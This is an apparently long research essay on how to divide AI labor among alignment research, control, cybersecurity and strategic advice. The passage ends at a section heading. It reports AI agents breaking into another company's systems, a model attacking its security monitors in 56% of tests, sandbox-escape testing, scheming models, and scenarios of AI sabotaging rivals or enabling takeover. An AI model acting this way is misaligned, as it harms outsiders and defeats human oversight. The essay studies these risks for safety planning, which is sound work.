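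Suppose an AI company has paused a large reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error, because agents in a separate test broke into another firm's computers. Engineers have since rebuilt the controls. The chief executive can resume the run now or wait six weeks for more tests.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer. It gathered more evidence of alignment while the largest run was on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

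"Should we resume?" is too broad for any later event to settle, so an adviser would first break it up.

| Question | Kind | What an AI adviser could do | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a rival release a comparable model within six weeks? | Forecast | Give a probability | Whether the rival does |
| If the run resumes now, will monitors record an attempt to reach an outside network within 30 days? | Forecast | Give a probability | The monitors' records, but only if the run resumes |
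| Do the new controls block the route the agents used? | Evidence | Repeat the attack and try variations | Engineers can reproduce any attack that works |
| Will the model still behave well after more training? | Evidence, and partly forecast | Compare earlier models' test results with how they behaved later | Partial, from tests and incidents during the run |
| How much risk to outsiders is worth accepting to save six weeks? | Value | Set out the consequences and point out inconsistencies | None |

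The forecast about the rival is the easiest to check. The forecast about the monitors is conditional on the run resuming, so if the company waits, nobody will find out whether it was right. Even if the run resumes, a clean record could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitors missed something.

On the evidence questions, an AI adviser can do some of the testing itself. OpenAI did something like this after a second pause in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October. A reported flaw is easy to confirm, but a report that no flaws remain is much weaker evidence, because the adviser may have missed one.

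Evidence about the model's behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried it. That result is encouraging, but the large run that OpenAI had held back was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

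The value question remains even if the adviser gets everything else right. It might estimate that the chance of a serious incident is 4% if the run resumes now and 1% if the company waits, and that waiting costs $60 million. Waiting removes 3 percentage points of risk, so it is worth the money if a serious incident would be worse than losing $2 billion. The adviser can calculate that threshold, but whether an incident would be that bad depends partly on how much the company cares about harm to other people.

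One run also couldn't show whether 4% was right. If a critic had estimated 1%, a run with no incident would barely favour the critic, since the chance of that result was 96% under one estimate and 99% under the other. The company would have to judge the adviser on more common events, such as false alarms and minor breaches, and hope that its accuracy on those carries over to rare disasters.

Companies may soon have to put their reasoning on these questions in writing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats full safety cases as a goal. In the definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses, a safety case argues that a system is "acceptably safe", so it depends on values as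 well as evidence. An AI adviser could help assemble the evidence, but someone else has to decide what is acceptable.

### When regulators and rivals must believe the answer

The chief executive can rely on an adviser that the company built, using data that nobody else sees. A regulator has good reason not to rely on it, because the company wants to resume and may have trained the adviser, chosen the tests and decided which results to hand over. In a pilot review, for example, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

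The epistemic tools could narrow this gap. Provenance tracing could show which claims in the company's safety case rest only on its own tests. A reliability tracker could show whether the company's earlier claims to have fixed problems turned out to be true. The regulator could also replace the company's name with a rival's in the evidence and check whether the adviser still recommended resuming.

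None of this gives outsiders access to the confidential evidence. To provide that access indirectly, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI auditor that both sides hire together. They would agree on its questions, and the auditor would go through the company's data and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then give both sides a report that answered the questions and stated whether it had good access and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. Afterward, the auditor's operator would delete the data.

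This is a proposal, and Forethought considers the really useful versions technologically difficult. A company could show the auditor fake records, so one of the first prototypes Forethought suggests is a system that tries to detect whether its environment is fake. Both sides would also need to trust whoever runs the auditor, unless the hardware could prove which program it was running. *Scaling Trust*, from the British government research agency ARIA, describes cryptography that can compute on private data without revealing it, but says the technique is not yet practical for many applications.

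A rival may care less about whether the run is safe than about whether the company will really wait, because the rival would lose ground by waiting alone. A promise might not be enough. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, and rolled back that commitment in February 2026. An auditor could tell the rival whether the run was still paused today, but the rival would again need a forecast of what the company would do next month.

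The company could also publish its forecasts. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues for making such information public, partly because many decision-makers will probably get advice from chatbots, which reason from public information. But publishing a forecast can change the outcome. If the company announced a 70% chance that its rival would release a model within six weeks, the rival might speed up, or delay to avoid looking reckless. Its behavior would then be a poor test of the original forecast.

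## How the uses are ranked and by what criteria

An author who ranks alignment research first among the uses of AI labor might mean that it matters most, that it must be done before the others, or that it should get the largest share of the labor. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. For example, builders lay the foundations of a house first, and the house would collapse without them, but most of the building time goes to other parts.

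The share of labor a use should get depends on how much value a little more labor would add, which usually falls as the use gets more of it. Suppose that doubling the labor on alignment research always adds three times as much value as doubling the labor on strategic advice. A planner dividing labor between the two from scratch should then give alignment research three quarters of it. But if alignment research already has 99 units and advice has one, a small amount of extra labor adds 33 times as much value in advice (1/1 compared with 3/99), even though doubling the labor would add more value in alignment research.

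### What the authors claim

The plainest ranking is in Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, which calls automated alignment research the most important application of AI labor. His essay on automating that research explains why. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and AI labor may soon be making AI more capable very quickly. If alignment research still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, Carlsmith expects a disaster unless the problem needs little work or developers hold back a great deal. He worries that they won't hold back enough.

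He ranks the uses by importance, and his ranking depends on that worry. If extreme restraint were available, he would go as far as possible with the labor people are most confident they can trust, which would probably be human labor for a while. Anyone who thinks AI advice could make a pause much more likely therefore has a reason to rank advice higher than he does. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* makes roughly this case, arguing that AI systems with enough strategic competence might see that letting AI improve itself was too dangerous and help people bring about a pause. The essay calls this an alternative "victory condition".

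Carlsmith is less definite about order. He suggests that AI may be able to help with coordination before it is capable enough to help with alignment research, so its use for coordination could start first even though alignment research matters more. He gives no figures for the share of AI labor each use should get, and declines to argue for a particular balance even between empirical and conceptual alignment research.

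He also doubts that people focused on safety should put their effort into what he calls "backdrop capacity", which includes a civilisation's wealth, health, institutions, wisdom and epistemology, because its influence on the risk of losing control of AI is too diffuse. He comes close to ranking collective epistemics low, although he accepts that better epistemics could improve risk evaluation. His doubt applies much less to strategic advice. The reader of *AI for AI safety* who wanted to make specific actors wiser called wise AI advisers an underrated use.

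Cotra told 80,000 Hours that alignment is "the foundation of everything else", meaning that a whole chain of AI systems, each helping to create the next, has to stay honest and steerable. Her claim that other work depends on alignment suggests an order but doesn't strictly require one, because in her plan people start using AI for other protective work before they are sure the systems are aligned. She introduces better collective reasoning among the "somewhat more speculative" uses, which seems to describe her confidence that it would work rather than how much it would matter if it did. She also names it last, after cyberdefence and biodefence, but she was answering a question aloud, so any ranking drawn from that order is only an inference.

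80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Zershaaneh Qureshi, 2025) ranks work on AI decision tools as "sometimes recommended". It says readers might do even more good in one of the organisation's top priority areas, and suggests that a few hundred people would be about right for now, because the field is immature and the work could do harm. The 80,000 Hours website lists power-seeking AI systems under "core problems" and AI-enhanced decision making under "emerging priorities". But these rankings are of careers, and a field can be a poor choice for most people today because nobody is sure what to build, yet still deserve a lot of AI labor later.

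Forethought thinks existential risk work undervalues all the AI tools on its list, including the technical ones. It expects that speeding up their development will often achieve more than direct technical work, because the people who do it help to direct much larger amounts of AI labor. It thinks the share of people in the field working on these tools could easily rise from the 30% it wants now to more than half by the time the tools are a big deal. Forethought doesn't rank its three groups of tools against each other. Epistemic tools come first on the list because people have to see a danger before they can deal with it, so the order doesn't imply that these tools matter most or that automated safety research matters least.

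Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* goes further, describing better prediction, agreement on what is true, well-advised decisions, easier negotiation and good governance as "more or less the whole problem". Elicit makes AI research tools, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The conclusion has some merit, because a society that could do all of this would probably be able to stop building dangerous systems. But if it chose to build them anyway, it would still need alignment research.

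The length of Carlsmith's discussion of a topic, like the order in which he discusses it, is a poor guide to how important he thinks it is. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the tenth essay in his series, he says that much of his focus so far has been on safety progress and less on risk evaluation, and then turns to capability restraint. Ranking the three by length up to that point would have put restraint last, although he had already called it extremely important in earlier essays.

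In Redwood Research's account, when people defer to AI systems, the strategic part of the systems' job is to set priorities among all the other tasks and decide when to advance capabilities. A mistake there could waste good work on all the other tasks. But Redwood suggests that if the first systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could keep that task until later systems were ready for it. Strategy might then be one of the most important tasks and also the last that people hand over. An AI adviser could still help in the meantime, since people would still be making the decisions.

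How labor is divided among the uses may matter less than how much labor safety gets in total. Cotra thinks the companies' plans are most likely to fail because the companies don't redirect much AI labor to safety. She imagines a company whose AI systems are equivalent to 100,000 very smart people, with only 100 working on safety. If those 100 were split equally among six uses, moving them all to one use would multiply its labor by six and leave the others with nothing. Raising safety's share from 0.1% to 1% would multiply the labor on every use by ten.

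### The size of the risk and what depends on what

What matters in ranking a use is how much it would reduce a risk, not just how large the risk is. This makes narrow and general uses awkward to compare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes over, and alignment research would cut that by a fifth. Suppose five other dangers have a 4% chance each, and better strategic advice would cut each of them by a tenth. Both uses then remove about two percentage points of risk. The figures are invented, but they show how strategic advice could match alignment research even if it were much less effective against any single danger.

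Alignment research ranks highest on dependence, because a misaligned system has reasons to sabotage almost any safety work it is given. Some uses depend on alignment research less than others. A modestly capable forecasting system with thousands of scored forecasts needs less of it than an adviser whose reasoning nobody can follow. Control provides some of the same support, so the other uses depend on having enough of either, and it is not obvious which of the two should get the next unit of labor.

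### How well AI does the work

Cotra fears that AI will lag at work far from machine-learning research, including epistemics, partly because AI is easiest to train on tasks where success shows quickly and is hard to fake. In October 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that AI systems helped her friends who did machine-learning research much more than they helped her, since she spent her time on grant decisions, emails and what she called "weird thinking". This fits her argument, though it is one person's experience from about a year ago, and AI changes quickly.

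The argument also implies that systems may be better at some parts of a single use than others. Someone can read a white paper and click a thumbs-up button, so developers can train a system to write papers that readers find plausible. Training a system to run a team of thousands of people and robots on a year-long plan is much harder. Systems that give strategic advice may learn to write recommendations that look good well before they learn to write ones that work.

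Distance from machine-learning research and looseness of feedback don't always go together. Geopolitical forecasting is far from machine learning, but *AI for AI safety* singles out forecasting for its concrete, quantitative feedback. Some alignment research, by contrast, concerns machine learning but gives very little feedback.

Carlsmith explains this by sorting fields according to how people evaluate work in them. In some fields, people can measure progress with a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they can test ideas with experiments or check them with formal proofs. In conceptual research, they rely almost entirely on thought and argument. This category includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and Carlsmith adds threat models and safety cases for AI. He is generally less worried about evaluating AI work on forecasting, cybersecurity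 or monitoring computer chips. Whether a use is technical or epistemic therefore doesn't determine how easy it is to evaluate.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that there is a similar gap within alignment research: AI is rapidly automating technical execution, but people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which directions matter. Africa thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. Carlsmith is less sure that conceptual work will lag. When he wrote his essay, the best systems already seemed to him better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish.

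### Follow AI's strengths or prepare for its weaknesses

If AI is going to be weak at advice, negotiation and philosophy, one response is to use it where it is strong. Cotra suggests that if AI became very good at mathematical research, for example, a funder could shift its technical grants towards more mathematical kinds of safety work, where the same money would achieve much more. She would also have funders encourage their grantees to keep testing whether AI can do their work, and to consider moving towards work that it can do. By this reasoning, strategic advice and epistemics should get little AI labor until the systems get better at them.

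The opposite response is to specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at, as Cotra recommends for stockpiles of masks and vaccines. Africa argues similarly that, as execution gets easier, alignment research should stop funding capacity for implementation, because senior researchers who choose directions well become much more valuable. By this reasoning, advice and epistemics deserve more human attention now because AI will be slow to help with them. For instance, people could collect records of good and bad decisions or train strategists to work without an AI adviser.

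These responses conflict only partly, because a society can put compute into what AI does well and people's time into what it does badly. But a funder can spend the same dollar on compute or on a salary, and still has to choose which research questions to fund. Which response is better depends on whether the strong uses can substitute for the weak ones. If more mathematics can make up for poor strategy, the funder should fund what AI does well. If safety needs both, extra mathematics soon adds little, and poor strategy limits progress.

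### Timing and neglect

A long lead time is a reason to start a project now and a reason not to start it once crunch time has begun. Cotra expects people to concentrate on short-term work by then. Patching software fits into crunch time fairly well, but building a forecasting system that rival governments trust does not, because the system needs a strong track record. A record of predicting events a year ahead takes more than a year to build, no matter how many copies of the system are running.

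Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot if everything is moving fast. *AI for epistemics* makes the stronger claim that near-term work is unusually important, because feedback loops could make a society's reasoning much better or much worse than it has ever been. Other work is better started later. Forethought expects some current projects to be obsolete soon, and when a job can wait until AI can do it cheaply, people can spend their time on something else.

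Neglect matters because extra effort usually achieves more where few others are working. Zershaaneh Qureshi's post *AI for societal decision making* lists as a possible pitfall that somebody would have built the tools anyway. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several reasons extra effort might achieve little. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or may invest less when others do the work. AI may later make the work trivial to reproduce, and new methods can make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation tools.

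Forethought replies that even a brief head start can be vital if it comes at a crucial time, and that some head starts compound. It suggests choosing applications that the market rewards poorly, or work that AI will automate slowly because it needs human input or biological experiments.

This makes neglect a better guide for a single funder than for a whole society. A foundation with a million dollars to spend should care whether a security company will do the job anyway. A government dividing all the AI labor in a country would still have to make sure enough of it went to cybersecurity, whoever did the work.

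### Whether the work speeds up AI itself

Some safety work also makes AI more capable, and many people worry that bringing powerful AI closer leaves less time to prepare. Forethought thinks how much this matters depends on the application. Automated negotiation tools, for example, are peripheral to AI progress. Building them might speed AI up by adding to hype and attracting investment, but it would also slow AI down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Automated research is a harder case, because learning to automate one field may help to automate another, and Forethought counts any resulting speed-up as a drawback.

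To judge whether a tool is worth building even if it speeds up AI, Forethought compares the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later without it. Suppose a tool arrives six months sooner but brings dangerous systems forward by two weeks. Building it makes sense if six months' use of it is worth more than the other preparation people would have done in those two weeks. Forethought adds that the benefits will outweigh the harms in some circumstances, however much a person dislikes faster progress. That is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which tools to build. Its more useful point is that going without such tools will become a greater disadvantage as AI does more of the work that matters.

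This criterion tends to count against alignment research. Carlsmith observes that scalable oversight is also central to capabilities research. He takes some comfort from this, since it gives companies strong economic reasons to work on oversight. But the same overlap can lower a use's score twice, once for speeding up AI and once for not being neglected.

Strategic advice may be less peripheral than negotiation. If judgement about which directions to pursue is the bottleneck in alignment research, as Africa argues, it could well be a bottleneck in capabilities research too. A system with better judgement would then speed up both.

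### Putting the criteria together

The table scores the six uses from 1 to 5 on each criterion, where 5 is the strongest case for giving the use AI labor now.

*Author's illustration. The scores are guesses and come from none of the sources.*

| Use | Reduces a large risk | Other uses depend on it | AI does it well | Quick results | Neglected | Little speed-up of AI | Total | Total with speed-up counted twice |
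|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Control | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Governance support | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Strategic advice | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Collective epistemics | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 23 |

With equal weights, alignment research comes first, one point ahead of control and strategic advice. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is the main danger might count the speed-up criterion twice, which would put strategic advice first and alignment research in a four-way tie for second. Counting it three times would put alignment research last.

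Changing a single disputed score can affect the ranking as much as changing a weight. Strategic advice scores 4 for neglect on the assumption that few companies will build tools for deciding whether to pause AI development, though many will sell business advice. If that score were lowered to 3, strategic advice would no longer lead when speed-up counts twice, and five uses would be tied.

The order also changes if the question is what people should work on before crunch time. Tasks that AI is weak at would then score higher, so a 5 for ability would become a 1, a 4 would become a 2, and so on. With equal weights and the other scores unchanged, strategic advice comes first, governance support second and cybersecurity last.

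Adding the scores is questionable because a use that AI couldn't do at all would still earn points for importance. Multiplying the scores for risk and ability avoids this problem. It gives alignment research 20, control 16, cybersecurity 15, strategic advice and governance support 8 each, and collective epistemics 6. The case for giving the epistemic uses a large share of AI labor now therefore depends heavily on whether AI is as weak at them as Cotra fears. Multiplication still scores each use as though the amount of work on the others were fixed, which would be a serious mistake if good advice makes alignment research more valuable.

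## Why epistemic and technical uses are treated as complements

Many people who want to use AI labor for safety think of its technical and epistemic uses as what economists call complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Suppose an AI company has a test that detects when a model is hiding its abilities, and the test flags the company's newest model. The company needs both technical work and the judgment to use it well. If the leaders dismiss the result as a false alarm and release the model anyway, the test has not reduced any risk. If they believe the result but nobody knows how to fix the model, they can only hold it back, and a competitor may release something similar a few weeks later.

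### The argument in steps

Technical results reduce risk only if somebody interprets them correctly and acts on them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough draft by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes how this could fail. Greenblatt and Larsen think it very plausible that, even with good evidence that AI systems are scheming, the government would be unconvinced or too incompetent to coordinate a slowdown. They want safety teams to prepare for a world in which developers repeatedly catch their models misbehaving and keep deploying them. They also recommend keeping records that outsiders can verify, because a rival company or country might suspect that somebody had staged the incident, and convincing it otherwise is a problem of collective epistemics that remains after the technical work of catching the model.

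Good judgment, in turn, reduces risk only if there is something useful to do. A chief executive who rightly concludes that a model can't be trusted has more options if engineers have built monitors that make it safe to use for some jobs. This half of the argument is weaker, because the executive could stop, which takes no technical breakthrough. But one company can't make others stop, and to be confident that they had, it would probably need inspection methods that depend partly on engineering.

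Greenblatt and Larsen consider the case of a responsible company that stops alone and lets its competitors overtake it. The company could put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever builds the most powerful systems. Even this plan depends on the company having technical results worth sharing and on competitors managing to use them, which Greenblatt and Larsen think may be unlikely.

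Judgment also matters inside technical research. The roadmap treats safety work as the product of labor, compute and judgment, including a researcher's taste in choosing problems. AI could make labor very plentiful without improving judgment nearly as much. In one estimate, Greenblatt calculates the speed-up in safety research by raising the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6, so when AI research runs 15 times as fast, safety research runs only about five times as fast. He expects safety to lag because people understand its problems less well and its results are harder to verify. Better judgment in AI systems could close some of that gap.

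### What AI systems would have to do once people defer to them

Greenblatt makes a more demanding version of the argument in a 2026 Redwood Research essay on deference. He asks what AI systems would need to manage the risks themselves if a developer were in such a hurry that people could not check most of the safety work. He assumes that the developer has dealt with scheming separately. He also says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that he would much rather buy more time.

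The AI systems would have to advance alignment, since each generation would help to build the next. They would also have to improve any of their own abilities that lagged behind. Human review would be of limited help, because if the systems did the equivalent of several years of conceptual research, people might need many months or even years to check it.

The AI systems would have to handle outside risks at the same time, such as a rival's AI becoming misaligned, terrorists misusing a model, or AI badly damaging the public's ability to find out what is true. Doing so can conflict with advancing alignment. Greenblatt thinks it might sometimes reduce total risk to let capabilities grow past the point where the systems can be confident of their successors' alignment, for instance if they urgently needed a new capability to slow down a more reckless project. A system making that choice would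 have to compare two dangers it couldn't measure well, and it might not be able to correct a mistake.

The systems would also try to buy time, perhaps by negotiating with a foreign adversary, sabotaging its project, or arguing for a change in policy. The hard questions here are also partly about values. Greenblatt asks how persuasive an AI should be allowed to be when lobbying a government, and whether the answer changes if a competing AI is already using superhuman persuasion.

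Finally, the systems would make the strategic choices about this work. None of these tasks gives quick, reliable feedback, so a system could be excellent at experiments and still manage the situation badly. Greenblatt wants AI systems to be wise, which for him partly means reasoning well even where little or nothing corrects their mistakes. He points out that letting the systems improve themselves is a difficult way to get there, because deciding how to improve an AI's judgment safely may itself take good judgment. He would leave that decision to people until the systems are better at it than people are.

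This argument is about the judgment of the AI systems that do the work, so it supports some epistemic uses much more directly than others. It gives a strong reason to train AI systems to reason well about strategy, a weaker reason to build a private adviser for a minister, and a still weaker reason to build fact-checking tools for the public. The roadmap suggests that truth-seeking systems would be useful well beyond safety research, but somebody would have to build products for those other uses and persuade people to use them.

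### The Basin of Good Deference

AI systems do not need perfect judgment at the start if each generation improves the next. Redwood Research's essay describes a "Basin of Good Deference", which contains AI systems that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so without causing a catastrophe along the way. The name comes from an older idea about corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge. A sufficiently corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible, so small initial flaws would shrink, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom.

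Greenblatt is fairly confident something like this basin exists, but he is unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. As a rough target, he suggests systems whose judgment matches that of top human experts in safety research. Those experts disagree strongly with each other, but he mostly rejects some people's objection that this shows the standard is too low. He thinks a thoughtful expert's way of reasoning would probably be good enough even if it were far from the best available, though its errors might make the effort five times slower.

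A fivefold slowdown could still matter a great deal. A project that would take one month with excellent judgment would take five with adequate judgment, and a rival might finish in three.

Staying in the basin takes effort that could otherwise go into making AI more capable. Greenblatt calls this extra effort the "deference-goodness tax" and measures it as a percentage of the research effort needed to reach a given level of capability. If that research takes 100 units of effort, a 20% tax means another 20 units to keep the systems aligned and wise. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or as high as 1,000%. He expects it to become small eventually, as AI systems find methods that keep working at higher levels of capability.

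A developer that does the extra safety work moves more slowly than one that doesn't, so it needs a lead. It doesn't necessarily need the whole lead in advance, because the AI systems can gain more time as they work. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that, if the AI systems get a good start, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

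The 90% figure assumes a good start, so it is not the overall chance that deference works. The good start may be the hardest part, and it requires, among other things, that the first systems are not scheming. If the chance of a good start were 40%, and deference always failed without one, the overall chance of success would be about 36%. Greenblatt and Larsen are quite pessimistic about the hurried scenario in their roadmap, where a responsible company leads by one to 12 months. They write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan.

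Greenblatt thinks that if AI companies act as he expects by default, slightly more of the risk comes from deferring to systems that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. For a company that tries hard to reduce the risk and has months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. A careful company may therefore gain more from extra technical work, while a careless one may run short of good judgment before it runs short of technical work.

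### Handing over early

Some people would hand over to AI systems early, before humans can check everything the systems do, because human work could be far too slow. Suppose a company has a three-month lead, and people would need between 25 and 125 years of conceptual work to deal with the dangers ahead. The work would have to go 100 to 500 times faster to finish within those three months.

AI systems might close a gap of that size if nobody had to check them. Greenblatt imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies running at perhaps 50 times human speed. If a hundred times as many workers got only ten times as much done, the combined speed-up would still be 500-fold. But if people had to understand each result before the systems could build on it, the speed-up might be closer to tenfold, which isn't nearly enough. Some supporters of an early handover conclude that the company has to rely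 on the AI systems' own judgment. If that judgment is clearly worse than a good human researcher's, a 500-fold speed-up will mostly produce mistakes sooner.

"Early" also refers to how capable the systems are. Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed for the job, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. The need for good judgment could raise that minimum. If AI systems become excellent programmers but remain poor strategists, a company may have to train much more powerful models before any are good enough at strategy. Training specifically for judgment would let the company defer to a weaker model, whose alignment would be easier to ensure. Some epistemic work would then reduce the technical work needed, at least at first, so it is partly a substitute for technical work as well as a complement.

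The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* acknowledges that training for better conceptual reasoning is capabilities research and could speed up AI progress. Such training could also make a misaligned system better at scheming. The ratio of the time the work needs to the length of the lead is also uncertain, because no one can estimate either with much confidence. Twenty-five years of work would have to go 100 times faster to fit into a three-month lead, but only 25 times faster to fit into a one-year lead.

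### An invented division of labor

Some simple mathematics helps to show how much the argument for complements establishes. Imagine 100 units of AI labor, with *x* going to technical work and *y* to epistemic work. The chance that people develop technical methods that work is

T = x / (x + 25).

The chance that they judge the situation correctly and act on it is

E = 0.5 + 0.5 × y / (y + 25).

Without any AI help, then, people make the right call half the time. Success requires both, so the chance of success is T × E. (This assumes that the two chances are independent. In reality, a reckless company might be bad at both.)

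The two kinds of work are complements in this model. Raising T from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.05 to the chance of success if E is 0.5, and 0.08 if E is 0.8. The table gives results for several ways of dividing the labor. In the last column the advice is poor, so AI help can raise E by at most 0.1 instead of 0.5.

*Author's illustration. The formulas and numbers are invented.*

| Technical units | Epistemic units | Success with good advice | Success with poor advice |
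|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 85 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 65 | 35 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the advice is good, the best split is about 65 to 35, which raises the chance of success from 0.40 to about 0.57. Moving the first ten units from technical to epistemic work achieves more than half of that gain, raising the chance to about 0.50.

If the advice is poor, the best split is about 85 to 15 in favor of technical work, and the gain over purely technical work is less than 0.02. The two kinds of work are still complements, because technical methods are worth more when people judge well, but epistemic labor doesn't improve judgment by much. An even split would be worse than purely technical work. If the advice were bad enough to lead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, any labor devoted to it would do harm.

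A planner usually won't know in advance which column applies. If each is equally likely, the best split is about 70 to 30, much closer to the split for good advice, because spending too little on good advice does more harm here than spending too much on poor advice. Different formulas could easily reverse that result.

Although technical and epistemic work are complements, each unit of compute in the model can go to only one of them. How to divide the labor depends on how quickly each kind of work runs into diminishing returns, how well people would judge without AI help, and whether AI advice is any good. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still give epistemic uses only 5% of the labor.

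### The case that they are rivals

The best plan also depends on the total amount of labor. With fewer than about 15 units, the best plan in the model is to put everything into technical work, even when the advice is good, because people can already judge correctly half the time without AI but have no technical methods until somebody develops them. Putting much labor into using those methods better makes sense only once they exist. Safety teams could be in this position if companies give safety a tiny share of their AI labor, as Cotra fears they will.

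Compute would be scarce even for a company that took safety seriously. Alignment research needs it for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. A team may, for example, train many slightly different models to find out which kinds of training lead to scheming. Chips running a strategic adviser can't be used for those experiments at the same time. The company in the roadmap has at most a year before others overtake it, and it would spend some of that time bringing its systems up to the standard for a handover.

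The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* shows how people who value judgment highly still set priorities when resources are short. It describes safety research and its implementation as the most important application of AI labor. Buying time becomes a high priority once AI is very useful for it, and improving AI epistemics is also a core application. Greenblatt and Larsen expect cyberdefence and biodefence to matter less in a hurried scenario than in a slower one. They would use AI for some of the easier defensive work and leave most of the rest.

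Scheming gives another reason to put technical work first. If a company spends months improving its models' strategic reasoning and then finds that they are scheming, some of the improvement may not carry over to replacements that aren't scheming. In the meantime, the company can't trust any of the models' advice. Greenblatt himself says that if AI systems are clearly scheming, developers should put less effort into building tests of the systems' judgment and improving performance on them, and more into eliminating the scheming.

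The scarcest resource may be people rather than chips. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that more capable AI would at some point stop speeding up safety research under human control, because the systems would have to wait for people to understand what they had done. Epistemic work is likely to make that wait longer. Say a safety team has 1,000 hours a week for review, an experiment takes one hour to check, and a strategy paper takes ten. Even if compute were free, checking 50 strategy papers would take half the team's time, leaving 500 fewer experiments checked.

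Good advice may also go to people who don't want it. The Redwood Research essay points out that an honest AI with good judgment might tell employees that their company had been reckless, which gives the company a reason to train out the honesty or avoid improving the model's judgment. Greenblatt imagines a leader who would rather have a 90% chance of personally building superintelligence, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. Better forecasts would do little to change this leader's mind. A good monitoring system might still catch a dangerous model, as long as someone at the company had the authority to turn the system on and respond to its alerts.

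### Replies to the case for rivalry

People who favour epistemic work can argue that judgment matters more when labor is scarce, because wasting labor is then more serious. Greenblatt's fivefold slowdown gives a rough idea of the possible waste. If poor judgment means that 100 units of labor do the work of 20, it would be worth using half of them to fix the problem, since the remaining 50 would then do the work of 50. But this assumes that the fix works. The argument is also for better judgment about research, which a company might get more cheaply by hiring one or two excellent research directors.

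A stronger reply is that a company that trains a model to reason well about uncertain questions can use the same model to plan experiments, assess a safety case and advise the chief executive. Greenblatt suggests training on forecasting, or on games that require decisions under uncertainty, in the hope that the skills transfer. The different uses would then share the training compute and compete only for the compute needed to run the model. This reply depends heavily on the skills transferring, and a model that forecasts elections well might have poor taste in alignment research.

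The work may also need different resources. Greenblatt expects that making AI systems safe to defer to depends more on thinking, and less on computing power for experiments, than capabilities research does. If so, a team short of chips for experiments could still make progress on strategy. But AI systems also need chips to think, so this would reduce competition for chips, not eliminate it.

The time available is less fixed than the case for rivalry assumes. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt and Larsen among the authors. A ten-year delay would greatly change the calculation behind early handover. The 25 to 125 years of conceptual work would have to be done at only 2.5 to 12.5 times human speed, so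 AI systems working at ten times human speed, with people checking the results, might do most or all of it in time. There would be much less need to rely on judgment that nobody could check.

Such an agreement would take both epistemic and technical work. Governments would need to understand the danger, believe each other's warnings, and have technical ways to verify that nobody was cheating. A company with a three-month lead can't assume that governments will manage this, but it would be a mistake to treat the three months as fixed and reject any use of AI labor that might extend them.

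The concern about human reviewers is harder to answer. Leaving strategic decisions to people at first would take up even more of the limited time of the few who are qualified to make them. AI help with checking might speed up review, but Greenblatt thinks it is unclear whether this can produce large gains in all the areas that matter. He is most worried about conceptual work, where people may not reach a reliable answer even with much more effort.

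## The objection that AI advice cannot be checked

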